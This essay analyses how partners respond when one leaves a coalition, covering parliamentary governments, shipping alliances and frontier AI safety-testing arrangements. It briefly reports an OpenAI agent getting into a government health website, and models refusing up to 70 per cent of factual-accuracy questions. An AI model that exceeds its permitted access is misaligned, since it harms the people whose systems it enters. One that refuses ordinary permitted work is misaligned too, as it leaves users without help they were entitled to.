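When a party leaves a coalition government, its former partners lose votes in parliament, which they can easily count and often replace. The remaining parties tend to respond within weeks. Governments break up often enough for political scientists to compare hundreds of cases, whereas large countries leave major treaties only occasionally.

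### Redivide, replace or call an election

When a party leaves a government, the remaining parties can try to win it back with a better share of ministries and policies, bring in another party, govern as a minority or hold an election. *Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections* (Lupia and Strøm, 1995) models this choice as bargaining in a parliament that can dismiss the government and dissolve itself. In the model, each party compares its share of the current government with what it could get from a new coalition or an election.

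Suppose parties X and Y govern together, Z is in opposition, and any two of the three have a majority. Holding office for the rest of the term is worth 12 to the governing parties, of which X gets 7 and Y gets 5. X and Y can redivide the 12 without losing any of it, but X and Z would use up 3 negotiating a new coalition, leaving 9 to share.

The polls then move in Y's favour. Y and Z would now both gain from an election, and together they have the votes to call one. Before they do, X, which expects only 4 from an election, can make one offer to either of them.

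| Y expects from an election | Z expects from an election | X keeps if it matches Y's figure | X keeps if it switches to Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Y gets a larger share |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Z replaces Y |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Election |

Y polls equally well in the first two rows, and there is no election in either. An election happens only when X cannot offer either of the other parties enough to prevent one.

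The time left in the term also matters. If the rest of the term were worth 10 instead of 12, X would keep only 3 in the first row after satisfying Y, so it would prefer the election. *Cabinet Terminations and Critical Events* derives predictions of this kind from Lupia and Strøm's model and tests them on 15 countries. As the next compulsory election approaches, an early election should become more likely, while the chance that a new government takes over without an election should stay flat or fall. The data gave the model "qualified support".

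Diermeier and Merlo (2000), in *Government Turnover in Parliamentary Democracies*, add minority governments and let the parties bargain in two periods. At the start of each period, the parties learn which policy will apply if no government forms and how each party would do in an immediate election. If a government is in office, the parties negotiate whether to keep it, perhaps with a new division of benefits, or end it. If they end it, they decide whether to form another at once. Diermeier and Merlo solve the second period first because what parties accept in the first depends on what they expect in the second.

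This model allows for reshuffles, replacements and early elections, but *Government turnover in parliamentary democracies* concludes that only minority governments break up. The three-party example doesn't support a claim that strong, since X and Y have a majority and can still face an election. The claim is also too strong for real governments, as Germany and the Netherlands show below. The model assumes that each party knows everything relevant and that parties can compensate one another for policies they dislike. Both assumptions often fail when coalition partners have stopped trusting each other.

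### Old partners often form the next government

In *Dying, surviving death, and reincarnating*, Pedrazzani and Zucchini (2023) studied how governments ended in 17 Western European countries between 1946 and 2021. They checked how many ministries stayed with the same party when one government replaced another between elections. If more than half did, they call the two governments highly similar.

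These highly similar replacements were the most common kind in almost every decade, and in the last two decades they were more common than early elections. For example, Italy's prime minister, Matteo Renzi, resigned in December 2016 after losing a referendum. His successor took office within days, and 79 per cent of ministries stayed with the same party.

An earlier study that Pedrazzani and Zucchini cite found that more than 20 per cent of new Western European cabinets between 1945 and 1999 had the same prime minister and parties as the one before. The figures suggest that a government crisis often ends with the same parties governing together again, but they don't show how often parties renegotiated successfully after an exit, because many of the governments ended without any party leaving.

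The difficulty of bargaining helps explain this. Suppose a government has parties with 40, 15 and 8 of the 100 seats in parliament. If the party with 8 leaves, the other two still have 55 and can divide its ministries between them. The departing party cannot form a majority with the opposition's 37 seats unless it also persuades the party with 15 to switch, and that party may prefer the extra ministries it would get by staying. In a government of only the two larger parties, the party with 15 could form a majority by joining the opposition, which would already hold 45 seats.

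Pedrazzani and Zucchini find that a similar government is more likely to return when the old one had more parties than it needed, when the opposition's policies are far from the middle of parliament, and when inflation has risen during the government's term. They suggest that a bad economy discourages opposition parties from joining, which would mean that the remaining partners find it hardest to recruit when they are already in trouble.

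Italy also replaced a coalition partner quickly. In August 2019 the League, which had done very well in that year's European elections, moved to bring down the government it belonged to. Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte resigned on 20 August. Two weeks later he was back in office, with the Democratic Party replacing the League as the Five Star Movement's partner. Only a third of ministries stayed with the same party, so the replacement also involved a lot of renegotiation. The League was polling well, like Y, but the other parties could form a majority without it.

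### Japan replaces a partner in ten days

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had been allied with Komeito, a smaller party with Buddhist roots, since 1999. The LDP chose Sanae Takaichi as its new leader on 4 October 2025. On 10 October Komeito left the coalition, saying the LDP had not done enough about political funding after a scandal over undeclared money. Komeito wanted tighter limits on company donations.

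Parliament still had to elect a prime minister. A candidate needs a majority to win in the first round, but only needs more votes than the other candidate to win a runoff. In the lower house, which has the final say, the LDP had 196 of the 465 seats. The two opposition parties most likely to agree on a rival, the Constitutional Democrats and the Democratic Party for the People, had 148 and 27 seats. With the 35 seats of the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), they would have had 210 and could have beaten Takaichi in a runoff.

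| Lower house, 233 needed for a majority | Seats |
|---|---|
| LDP alone | 196 |
| LDP with Komeito | 220 |
| LDP with JIP | 231 |

JIP could therefore decide which side governed, and it talked to both. It signed an agreement with the LDP on 20 October, ten days after Komeito left. Takaichi became prime minister the next day with 237 votes in the lower house, including a few from independents.

JIP joined mostly in exchange for policy commitments. Its leader, Hirofumi Yoshimura, insisted on cutting the number of lower-house seats by a tenth, and the LDP agreed to submit a bill. The LDP also agreed to work on lower social insurance premiums and on a second capital, a role JIP wants for its home city of Osaka. JIP took no ministries, so the parties avoided an argument over how to divide them, and JIP could leave more easily.

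It also wanted to ban company donations, which went further than the limits Komeito had asked for. But it agreed to leave the question to further talks, with a conclusion due by September 2027, so the LDP avoided conceding the point over which Komeito had left, at least for now. A new partner with different priorities can require smaller concessions than winning back the one that left, even if both agree on the issue that caused the exit.

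JIP brought the LDP 11 more lower-house seats than Komeito had, but two fewer in the upper house, where Komeito had 21 and JIP had 19, and neither pairing had a majority. The larger loss was the votes of Komeito's supporters, many of them members of the Soka Gakkai religious movement, who had backed LDP candidates in constituencies where Komeito did not stand. Estimates commonly put this support at 10,000 to 20,000 votes per constituency, enough to decide close contests. JIP could not offer anything similar, because its strength was in Osaka, where it held all 19 constituencies and competed with the LDP.

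Despite this loss, the LDP won 316 seats in the election Takaichi called for February 2026. Her popularity may have hidden the effect of losing Komeito's votes, so the result does not show that those votes were unimportant.

The seat-cutting bill reached parliament in December 2025, but the session ended without a vote. The February election then gave the LDP a lower-house majority of its own, so it no longer needed JIP to pass laws there. A newcomer that joins a coalition in return for promises risks its partners no longer needing it when those promises fall due.

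### Germany and the Netherlands find nobody

In Germany, the remaining partners forced the exit. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, on 6 November 2024 after a long dispute about the budget and borrowing. Lindner's party, the Free Democrats, then left the government. The Social Democrats and the Greens had 324 of the 733 seats, 43 short of a majority.

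Two small left-wing parties had 38 seats between them, too few to fill the gap. The far-right AfD had enough, but no other party would govern with it. That left the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, with 196 seats. They were polling at about a third of the vote, roughly twice the Social Democrats' share, and the next regular election was less than eleven months away. They had little reason to become junior partners for a few months when they could expect to lead the next government. This case matches the third row of the example, where the government could offer nothing worth as much as an election.

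The Social Democrats and Greens carried on as a minority government. They could stay in office because the German constitution lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing another, but they needed opposition votes to pass any law. Scholz deliberately lost a confidence vote on 16 December, which allowed an election in February 2025. The Christian Democrats won it and formed a government with the Social Democrats on 6 May, six months after the break. The two parties had also held a majority together in the old parliament, so the election mainly changed who would lead and on what terms.

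The Dutch government fell on 3 June 2025, when Geert Wilders took his Freedom Party out of a four-party coalition because the others would not agree to his asylum plans. The coalition had won 88 of the 150 seats, but the three remaining parties had won only 51, 25 short of a majority.

The largest opposition group, an alliance of Greens and Labour, had won exactly 25 seats. But its policies on asylum, climate and taxes were far from those of the three parties, and with a majority of one, any single member of parliament could have brought down the new government. The smaller opposition parties were closer in policy, but the government would have needed several of them. The four original partners had taken more than seven months to form their coalition after the 2023 election, so another round of multi-party talks was unattractive.

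Some of the obvious candidates to replace Wilders's party also stood to gain from an election. The Christian Democrats rose from 5 seats to 18 in October 2025, and the liberal party D66 from 9 to 26. The remaining partners stayed on as caretakers, but in August one of them, New Social Contract, left the weakened coalition as well. It had won 20 seats in 2023 and lost them all in October. It left over a dispute about sanctions on Israel, so its exit is not good evidence that the first exit triggered a second. A new minority government took office only in February 2026, almost nine months after Wilders left.

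Both coalitions broke up while they held majorities, which should not happen in Diermeier and Merlo's model. The Dutch case also fits poorly with the idea that replacement is easiest early in a term, since the government was less than a year old. Having more of the term left makes a new coalition more valuable, but that doesn't help if no acceptable combination of parties has enough seats.

### Whether the leaver can come back

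*The Role of Parties' Past Behavior in Coalition Formation* (Tavits, 2008) tested whether parties are punished for leaving a coalition, using data from eastern and western Europe from 1950 to 2006. If a coalition broke up in conflict or because one party withdrew, the parties in the conflict were less likely to govern together again. The defector lost credibility only with its former partners, and other parties were still willing to work with it.

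Tavits ran further tests and concluded that former partners do punish defectors, rather than avoiding them only because they disagree about policy. Punishing a defector can also hurt the former partners, since they give up a possible ally, and the punishment is likely to be weakest where they have few other ways to reach a majority.

Using European data, Martin and Stevenson (2009) find that parties that have recently worked together are generally more likely to form a coalition again, though this depends on how the last one ended. A party that leaves after a public fight therefore loses this advantage, in addition to any punishment.

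Komeito's experience fits Tavits's finding. Three months after leaving the LDP, it formed a joint party with the Constitutional Democrats, the main opposition party, to fight the February election, but the joint party won only 49 seats. Voters also punished the two European parties that had left their governments. The Free Democrats fell below the 5 per cent needed to enter the German parliament, and Wilders's party dropped from 37 seats to 26. Other parties also ruled out governing with Wilders, including some that had never been his partners. Many had refused before he walked out, so his exit can explain only part of this.

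### Firms that leave for a better partner

Container shipping lines form alliances to share ships. Each line supplies some of the ships on a route and gets space on all of them, so customers have more sailings to choose from than any member could offer alone. A line that leaves takes its ships and loses its space on the other members' ships.

In *Built to Last but Falling Apart*, Greve, Baum and colleagues (2010) try to explain why members withdraw from alliances. Their model sets cohesion, which holds partners together, against friction, which drives them apart. Both can arise between two firms, in the wider network of alliances and in the market where the firms compete, and each level can affect the others. They applied the model to data on global liner shipping from 1991 to 2004.

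In *Greener Pastures* (2013), Greve, Mitsuhashi and Baum argue that a firm may leave even an alliance that is working well because it has found a better match elsewhere. They predict that a firm is more likely to withdraw when more outside firms would suit it better than its current partners, especially if those firms are likely to start new alliances and so be available.

The two explanations call for different responses. Partners can reduce friction by settling disputes, but that will not keep a member that has had a better offer. They would have to improve its terms or watch for when an attractive rival partner becomes free.

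This is roughly what happened to THE Alliance, whose members were Hapag-Lloyd of Germany, ONE of Japan, HMM of South Korea and Yang Ming of Taiwan. They had planned to work together until 2030. In January 2023 the two largest container lines, MSC and Maersk, announced that their own partnership would end in January 2025. Maersk was looking for a new partner, and in January 2024 it and Hapag-Lloyd announced the Gemini Cooperation, which would start in February 2025. They aimed for more than 90 per cent of their ships to arrive on time, far above the industry's usual rate.

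Hapag-Lloyd's three partners had about a year to prepare for its departure. In September 2024 they announced that they would continue as a smaller group, the Premier Alliance, for five years from February 2025. On the same day they announced an agreement with MSC to exchange space on nine services between Asia and Europe, where losing Hapag-Lloyd's large ships would affect them most.

The three lines had therefore renegotiated and found a partial replacement. MSC took over some of Hapag-Lloyd's function without joining the alliance, in exchange for space on the three lines' ships. They did not have to give MSC a say in the rest of the alliance or find one line that could match Hapag-Lloyd on every route. MSC was willing because it was losing Maersk as a partner at the same time. Its help is less secure than a member's would be, since MSC runs its own worldwide network and competes with all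 three.

Hapag-Lloyd did not benefit from being replaced after it left. It has no right to space on MSC's ships or the Premier Alliance's, and those ships compete with its own for customers. Similarly, a party that wants ministries loses them to its successor when it leaves a government, though a party that cares mainly about policy may still benefit from what the new government does.

### Why some replacements took days and others failed

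| Leaver | Gap | Who could fill it | Time to a new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The League, Italy, 2019 | A majority | Democratic Party | 2 weeks |
| Komeito, Japan, 2025 | Enough votes to elect a prime minister | JIP | 10 days |
| Free Democrats, Germany, 2024 | 43 seats | Christian Democrats, who preferred an election | 6 months |
| Freedom Party, Netherlands, 2025 | 25 seats | One distant party or several small ones | Almost 9 months |
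| Hapag-Lloyd, shipping, 2025 | Ships, mainly between Asia and Europe | MSC, for part of it | Under 8 months, before the exit took effect |

A fixed threshold makes the search for a replacement easier because the partners know when they can stop. The LDP needed only enough votes to win on 21 October, not a partner that matched Komeito in every respect, and it could put off deciding what to do without Komeito's voters. A threshold can also rule out partial solutions. The Dutch parties would still have lacked a majority with 24 more seats, whereas the shipping lines could use any extra space MSC gave them.

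Parties in a parliament already know every possible replacement, including its size and most of its policies, so they don't spend time finding and vetting newcomers as a consortium does. The LDP had also recently dealt with JIP, which voted for the government's budget earlier in 2025 in return for free high-school tuition. The German and Dutch parties knew their possible replacements just as well, but were discouraged by what they knew.

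Ready-made terms made it easier to reach new agreements in Japan and in shipping. JIP arrived with a list of demands and did not ask for ministries, so the two parties could quickly agree on what to promise and what to postpone. Shipping lines routinely exchange space, so MSC and the three lines could use a familiar kind of contract. Dutch parties, by contrast, usually negotiate a detailed programme for government before they take office.

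A deadline speeds up a deal only if missing it would hurt the parties whose agreement is needed. The vote for prime minister put pressure on the LDP, which could have ended up in opposition, and JIP's offer was worth most before that vote. Germany's deadline, the next regular election, worked against a replacement because the Christian Democrats expected to do well whenever the election came and could wait for it.

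## What frontier AI developers share in safety testing and how that cooperation has been interrupted

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, cannot fully replace a partner that stops sharing its unreleased models for testing. Only OpenAI, for example, can give others access to an unreleased OpenAI model, so no newcomer could provide it instead. Other contributions, such as test methods, reports of flaws and money, are easier to replace, as was shipping capacity when Hapag-Lloyd left its alliance and the remaining lines could get space on another company's ships.

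In late 2026, frontier AI developers share safety tests, results and incident reports through several separate arrangements, most of them voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest to a shared-testing consortium, a group of developers that pool such material or test one another's models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's six members were the four founders, Amazon and Meta.

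In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The second is threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

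The Frontier Model Forum reports in its *Progress Update* that members have since shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. These rivals have reason to cooperate on this, since each loses customers if someone copies its model.

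The sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A member could therefore contribute very little without leaving, and its partners might not notice, because they can't easily tell whether a company that reports no new jailbreaks has found none or is withholding them.

The founders published conditions for joining when they launched the Forum. A member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. This resembles accession by standard, although somebody still has to judge whether a candidate's commitment is strong enough. The terms for leaving are harder to establish. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion forum, points out that the full sharing agreement is not public.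 Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company that left would have to delete the jailbreaks it had received or keep them confidential.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing also differs from incident reporting. In slides for the US standards agency NIST, the Forum describes incident reporting as one-way, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong. Forum members can warn each other about a weakness before anyone exploits it, and may still have to report to a government afterwards.

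### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

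Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its factual accuracy tests, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Each company therefore learned something about its own models that its rival was better placed to notice.

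The two companies pooled less than this may suggest, because all the models were already on sale and each company could, as an ordinary customer, have run many of the same tests on the other's models. The exercise also did not commit either company to repeating it, so either could have stopped without withdrawing from anything.

Even access to released models can end abruptly. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms of service that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A developer can therefore stop selling to a rival and still let it test the model, but in this case Anthropic also decided what counted as testing.

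### Access for governments and outside evaluators

The British government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities and risks of misuse. Developers have usually let it do so before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. A developer can give either body an unreleased model for safety testing without disclosing commercial secrets to its rivals.

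In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. These are separate promises, not an agreement between the companies. If Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI would have a good excuse to drop its own, but no formal claim against Anthropic.

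Later that month six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. The accord is voluntary, and it commits each company to having its own models checked but not to pooling the results.

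### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body with more authority than the Forum. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as expecting industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

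OpenAI confirmed on 15 September only that it, Google and Anthropic were working on the idea of a standards body for frontier AI. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body's name was tentative.

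The most detailed account of the plan is Li Jia's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The new body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify outside auditors and specify what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, how it would divide the work with CAISI or who could join, but it did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

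The three companies modeled the planned body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's authority comes partly from a law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker cannot leave and carry on its business as before. No such law would support the planned body, and nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. A developer that disliked its standards could presumably leave and keep selling its models. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

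| Arrangement | What the parties pool | Who can see it | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | A signed agreement to share voluntarily |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise | Access to released models, test results | The two companies, then the public | Nothing after the exercise ended |
| Government testing | Access to unreleased models | The institute, which publishes some findings | Voluntary arrangements with each developer |
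| Embedded evaluators | Access inside each company | The evaluators | Separate public pledges |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Test standards, incident rules, industry money | Undecided | Undecided |

### The UK institute loses early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic gave American organisations access for testing before the release but not the UK institute, which had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

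On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

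A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The UK institute's early access to Astra seems inconsistent with that account, unless US authorities had finished testing Astra first.

It is also unclear whether the same policy explains the missing Mythos model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the American request, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Anthropic may therefore have been following an earlier instruction, or it may have chosen to be cautious.

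The interruption was short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US had reversed its position. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he is confident about the latest generation of models but warns that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

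A six-week interruption matters more for AI testing than for a treaty, because a developer can release several models in that time. Once its access was restored, the institute could test any models released in the meantime, but it was too late for the developer to fix flaws before the public could use them.

This episode does not fit coalition theory well. Neither company seems to have wanted a better deal from the institute, and neither ended its relationship with it. The request came from the US government, which was not a party to their arrangements. An exit fee or a better share would not have addressed that request, since the companies could hardly ignore their own government to avoid a British penalty. Britain had to negotiate with the US government instead. A replacement would not have helped either, because no other developer could have supplied the missing models.

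On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into an incident in which an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, got into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. There is no draft law yet, and nobody has said which companies it would cover. If the US government again asked a developer to withhold a model, a law like this might force the developer to either refuse the request or stay out of the Australian market. That would give companies a stronger incentive to allow evaluation than a voluntary arrangement does, but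 some might choose to stay out.

### Who did not sign the Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of evaluation material and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways of shutting the models down.

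The version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* published by Government.nl (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions.

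Google did not sign, but it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and is helping to plan the Standards Authority, so its absence does not mean that it refuses to cooperate on testing. Amazon, another Forum member, also did not sign, and only half of the Forum's members did. None of the absent companies withdrew from anything, and the signatories had never been able to count on their contributions.

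Companies that stayed out may still benefit, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a public repository. Google and Meta could use the others' test methods without contributing their own. A company might join anyway to influence the common standards, or because its customers expect it to.

The commitments leave developers a lot of freedom. Signatories support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that it is not clear how anyone will enforce it. A signatory could probably ignore much of the text without having to withdraw.

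The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the Japanese developer Sakana AI as a signatory, along with nine other companies and only six countries. The Dutch government's version, a day later, left Sakana AI out and gave no reason. The company may have changed its mind, or somebody may have listed it by mistake. Its absence is not enough to show that it withdrew, particularly since the list was still changing.

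All four of the Forum's founders were still members in June 2026, three years after they launched it. The interruptions described here involved withheld access or refusals to sign, so they provide no direct evidence of how developers respond when one of them formally leaves. This is one reason to work through a hypothetical exit in detail.

### What competition law allows rivals to share

Developers that want to cooperate more closely also have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

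Sharing a jailbreak, a test method or an account of a past incident should usually pass this test, because it tells a rival little about what a company will charge or launch. Sharing future prices, release dates or training plans is much riskier. A developer that lets partners test an unreleased model may reveal some of this information anyway. An independent laboratory can reduce that risk by testing each company's model separately and telling the other companies only about flaws that might affect them.

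An agreement to delay releases until everyone has finished testing would carry more legal risk, since it limits what the companies sell, and a safety motive may not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would have a better argument if they agreed on a test and let each company decide when to release its model.

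Standards can also exclude competitors. In September 2026, Cohere's chief executive accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Li reports similar worries that the planned Standards Authority could keep some developers, especially those with open models, from helping to write the rules. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the association's role in writing safety codes did not make the steel pipe makers immune from antitrust liability.

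The same concern limits how far partners can discourage exit by withholding benefits from a leaver. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. This rule would pose little risk to a small group of testers. But if all the leading developers belonged to a group and customers had come to expect its certificate, the group would need good reasons to refuse that certificate to a former member.

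US officials have given developers mixed signals about cooperating. Li reports that in 2026 the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Such encouragement does not change the law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share safety information.

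A 2015 law already protects companies from competition claims when they share information about cyber threats. Congress originally set it to expire in September 2025, so developers need to check that it still applies. The law covers only cybersecurity, which leaves out much of what the Forum's members share about dangerous capabilities.

A law on joint research may suit a testing consortium better. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of the venture, a competitor that successfully sues them can generally recover only its actual losses, not three times that amount. Courts must also judge the venture's research under the rule of reason. The law doesn't protect partners who exchange price or sales information that the research doesn't need. To keep the protection, the partners must report each departure or new member within 90 days.

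## Working through a developer's exit from a shared-testing consortium

Suppose five frontier AI developers, A to E, have formed a shared-testing consortium, and a sixth, F, has stayed outside. Each member gives the consortium's laboratory access to each new model 30 days before releasing it. The members also share jailbreaks, test results and incident reports, and split the laboratory's costs. A then leaves because it wants to release its models without waiting.

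No consortium like this exists, and all the numbers are illustrative. The payoffs come from the six-party example, in which each of five members gets 13.5 a year and each of four remaining partners gets 10 on new terms.

### Listing what A took away

B, C, D and E can list A's contributions and ask who else could make each one, so they don't have to find one party that can do everything A did.

| What A supplied | Who could supply it now |
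|---|---|
| Its unreleased models, for testing | Only A |
| Testers, tools and computing power | An outside evaluator, a government institute or F |
| Reports of its own incidents | Only A, though a law might make it tell a government |
| Money | The remaining partners or F |

F could offer its own models for testing, which would make those models safer but wouldn't help the partners learn anything about A's. A might still let a government institute test its models, but the partners would learn only what the institute published.

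The partners also can no longer see how capable A's unreleased models are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can each hold back or race ahead. In that model, a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to stop holding back.

Testers are easier to replace. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends that developers test one another's models, partly because each laboratory has its own blind spots. An evaluator that works with several developers might notice many of the things the departed developer would have noticed. A government institute may have less capacity to spare. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt whether CAISI,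 the American institute, has enough expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models.

Suppose testers, tools and money made up 2 of A's 5 units of effort, and an evaluator will supply those 2 units for a fee of 3. The units are worth 8 to the four partners together, so after the fee they gain 5 without giving anyone a seat. If F took the seat and contributed as much as A had, they would gain 14 before paying F and covering recruitment costs. Hiring the evaluator is the better choice only if those costs, including F's payment, exceed 9.

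### How much A still gets from outside

Let s be the share of the consortium's benefit that reaches outsiders. If the four partners renegotiate, they make 16 units of effort. A gets 16s from them, 1 from F's effort and 0.5 from its own effort after costs, for a total of 16s + 1.5. That total exceeds the 13.5 A had as a member only if s is above 0.75.

If F takes the seat, the threshold falls to 0.52, the figure already worked out for a leaver that is certain to be replaced.

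| Partners' response | A's payoff outside | A gains by leaving if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate | 16s + 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Renegotiate and hire the evaluator | 18s + 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Carry on at the old effort | 20s + 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Give F the seat | 25s + 0.5 | 0.52 |

Hiring an evaluator therefore gives A less reason to leave than filling its seat does. The table assumes that outsiders benefit in full from each other's safety work. If only a share s of that work reached others too, the threshold would be 0.75 for renegotiating and 0.50 for giving F the seat.

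A smaller s also makes the group of four more stable. If B left after A, it would get 9s + 2.5, which is more than the 10 it gets as a member only if s is above about 0.83.

Some of the consortium's work benefits almost everyone. A can use any test the partners publish, and it gains if the industry has fewer accidents, since a serious accident at one developer could drive customers away from the others or bring strict new laws. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits whichever firm caused it, so a firm gains as much from avoiding the disaster whether or not it helped prevent it. A real accident would probably hurt the developer responsible most, so s is probably below 1 even here.

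Other benefits stay mostly with the members. B still learns about flaws in its own model from private tests, which A no longer gets. A also no longer sees reports of threats, such as a list of accounts that someone is using to copy members' models. Jailbreaks are an intermediate case, because A no longer receives them from the partners but may learn of them later from public research.

If 60 per cent of the benefit comes from fewer accidents, where s is 0.9, and 40 per cent comes from private results and reports, where s is 0.1, the overall s is 0.58. A then gains by leaving if F takes A's seat, but not if the partners renegotiate or hire the evaluator.

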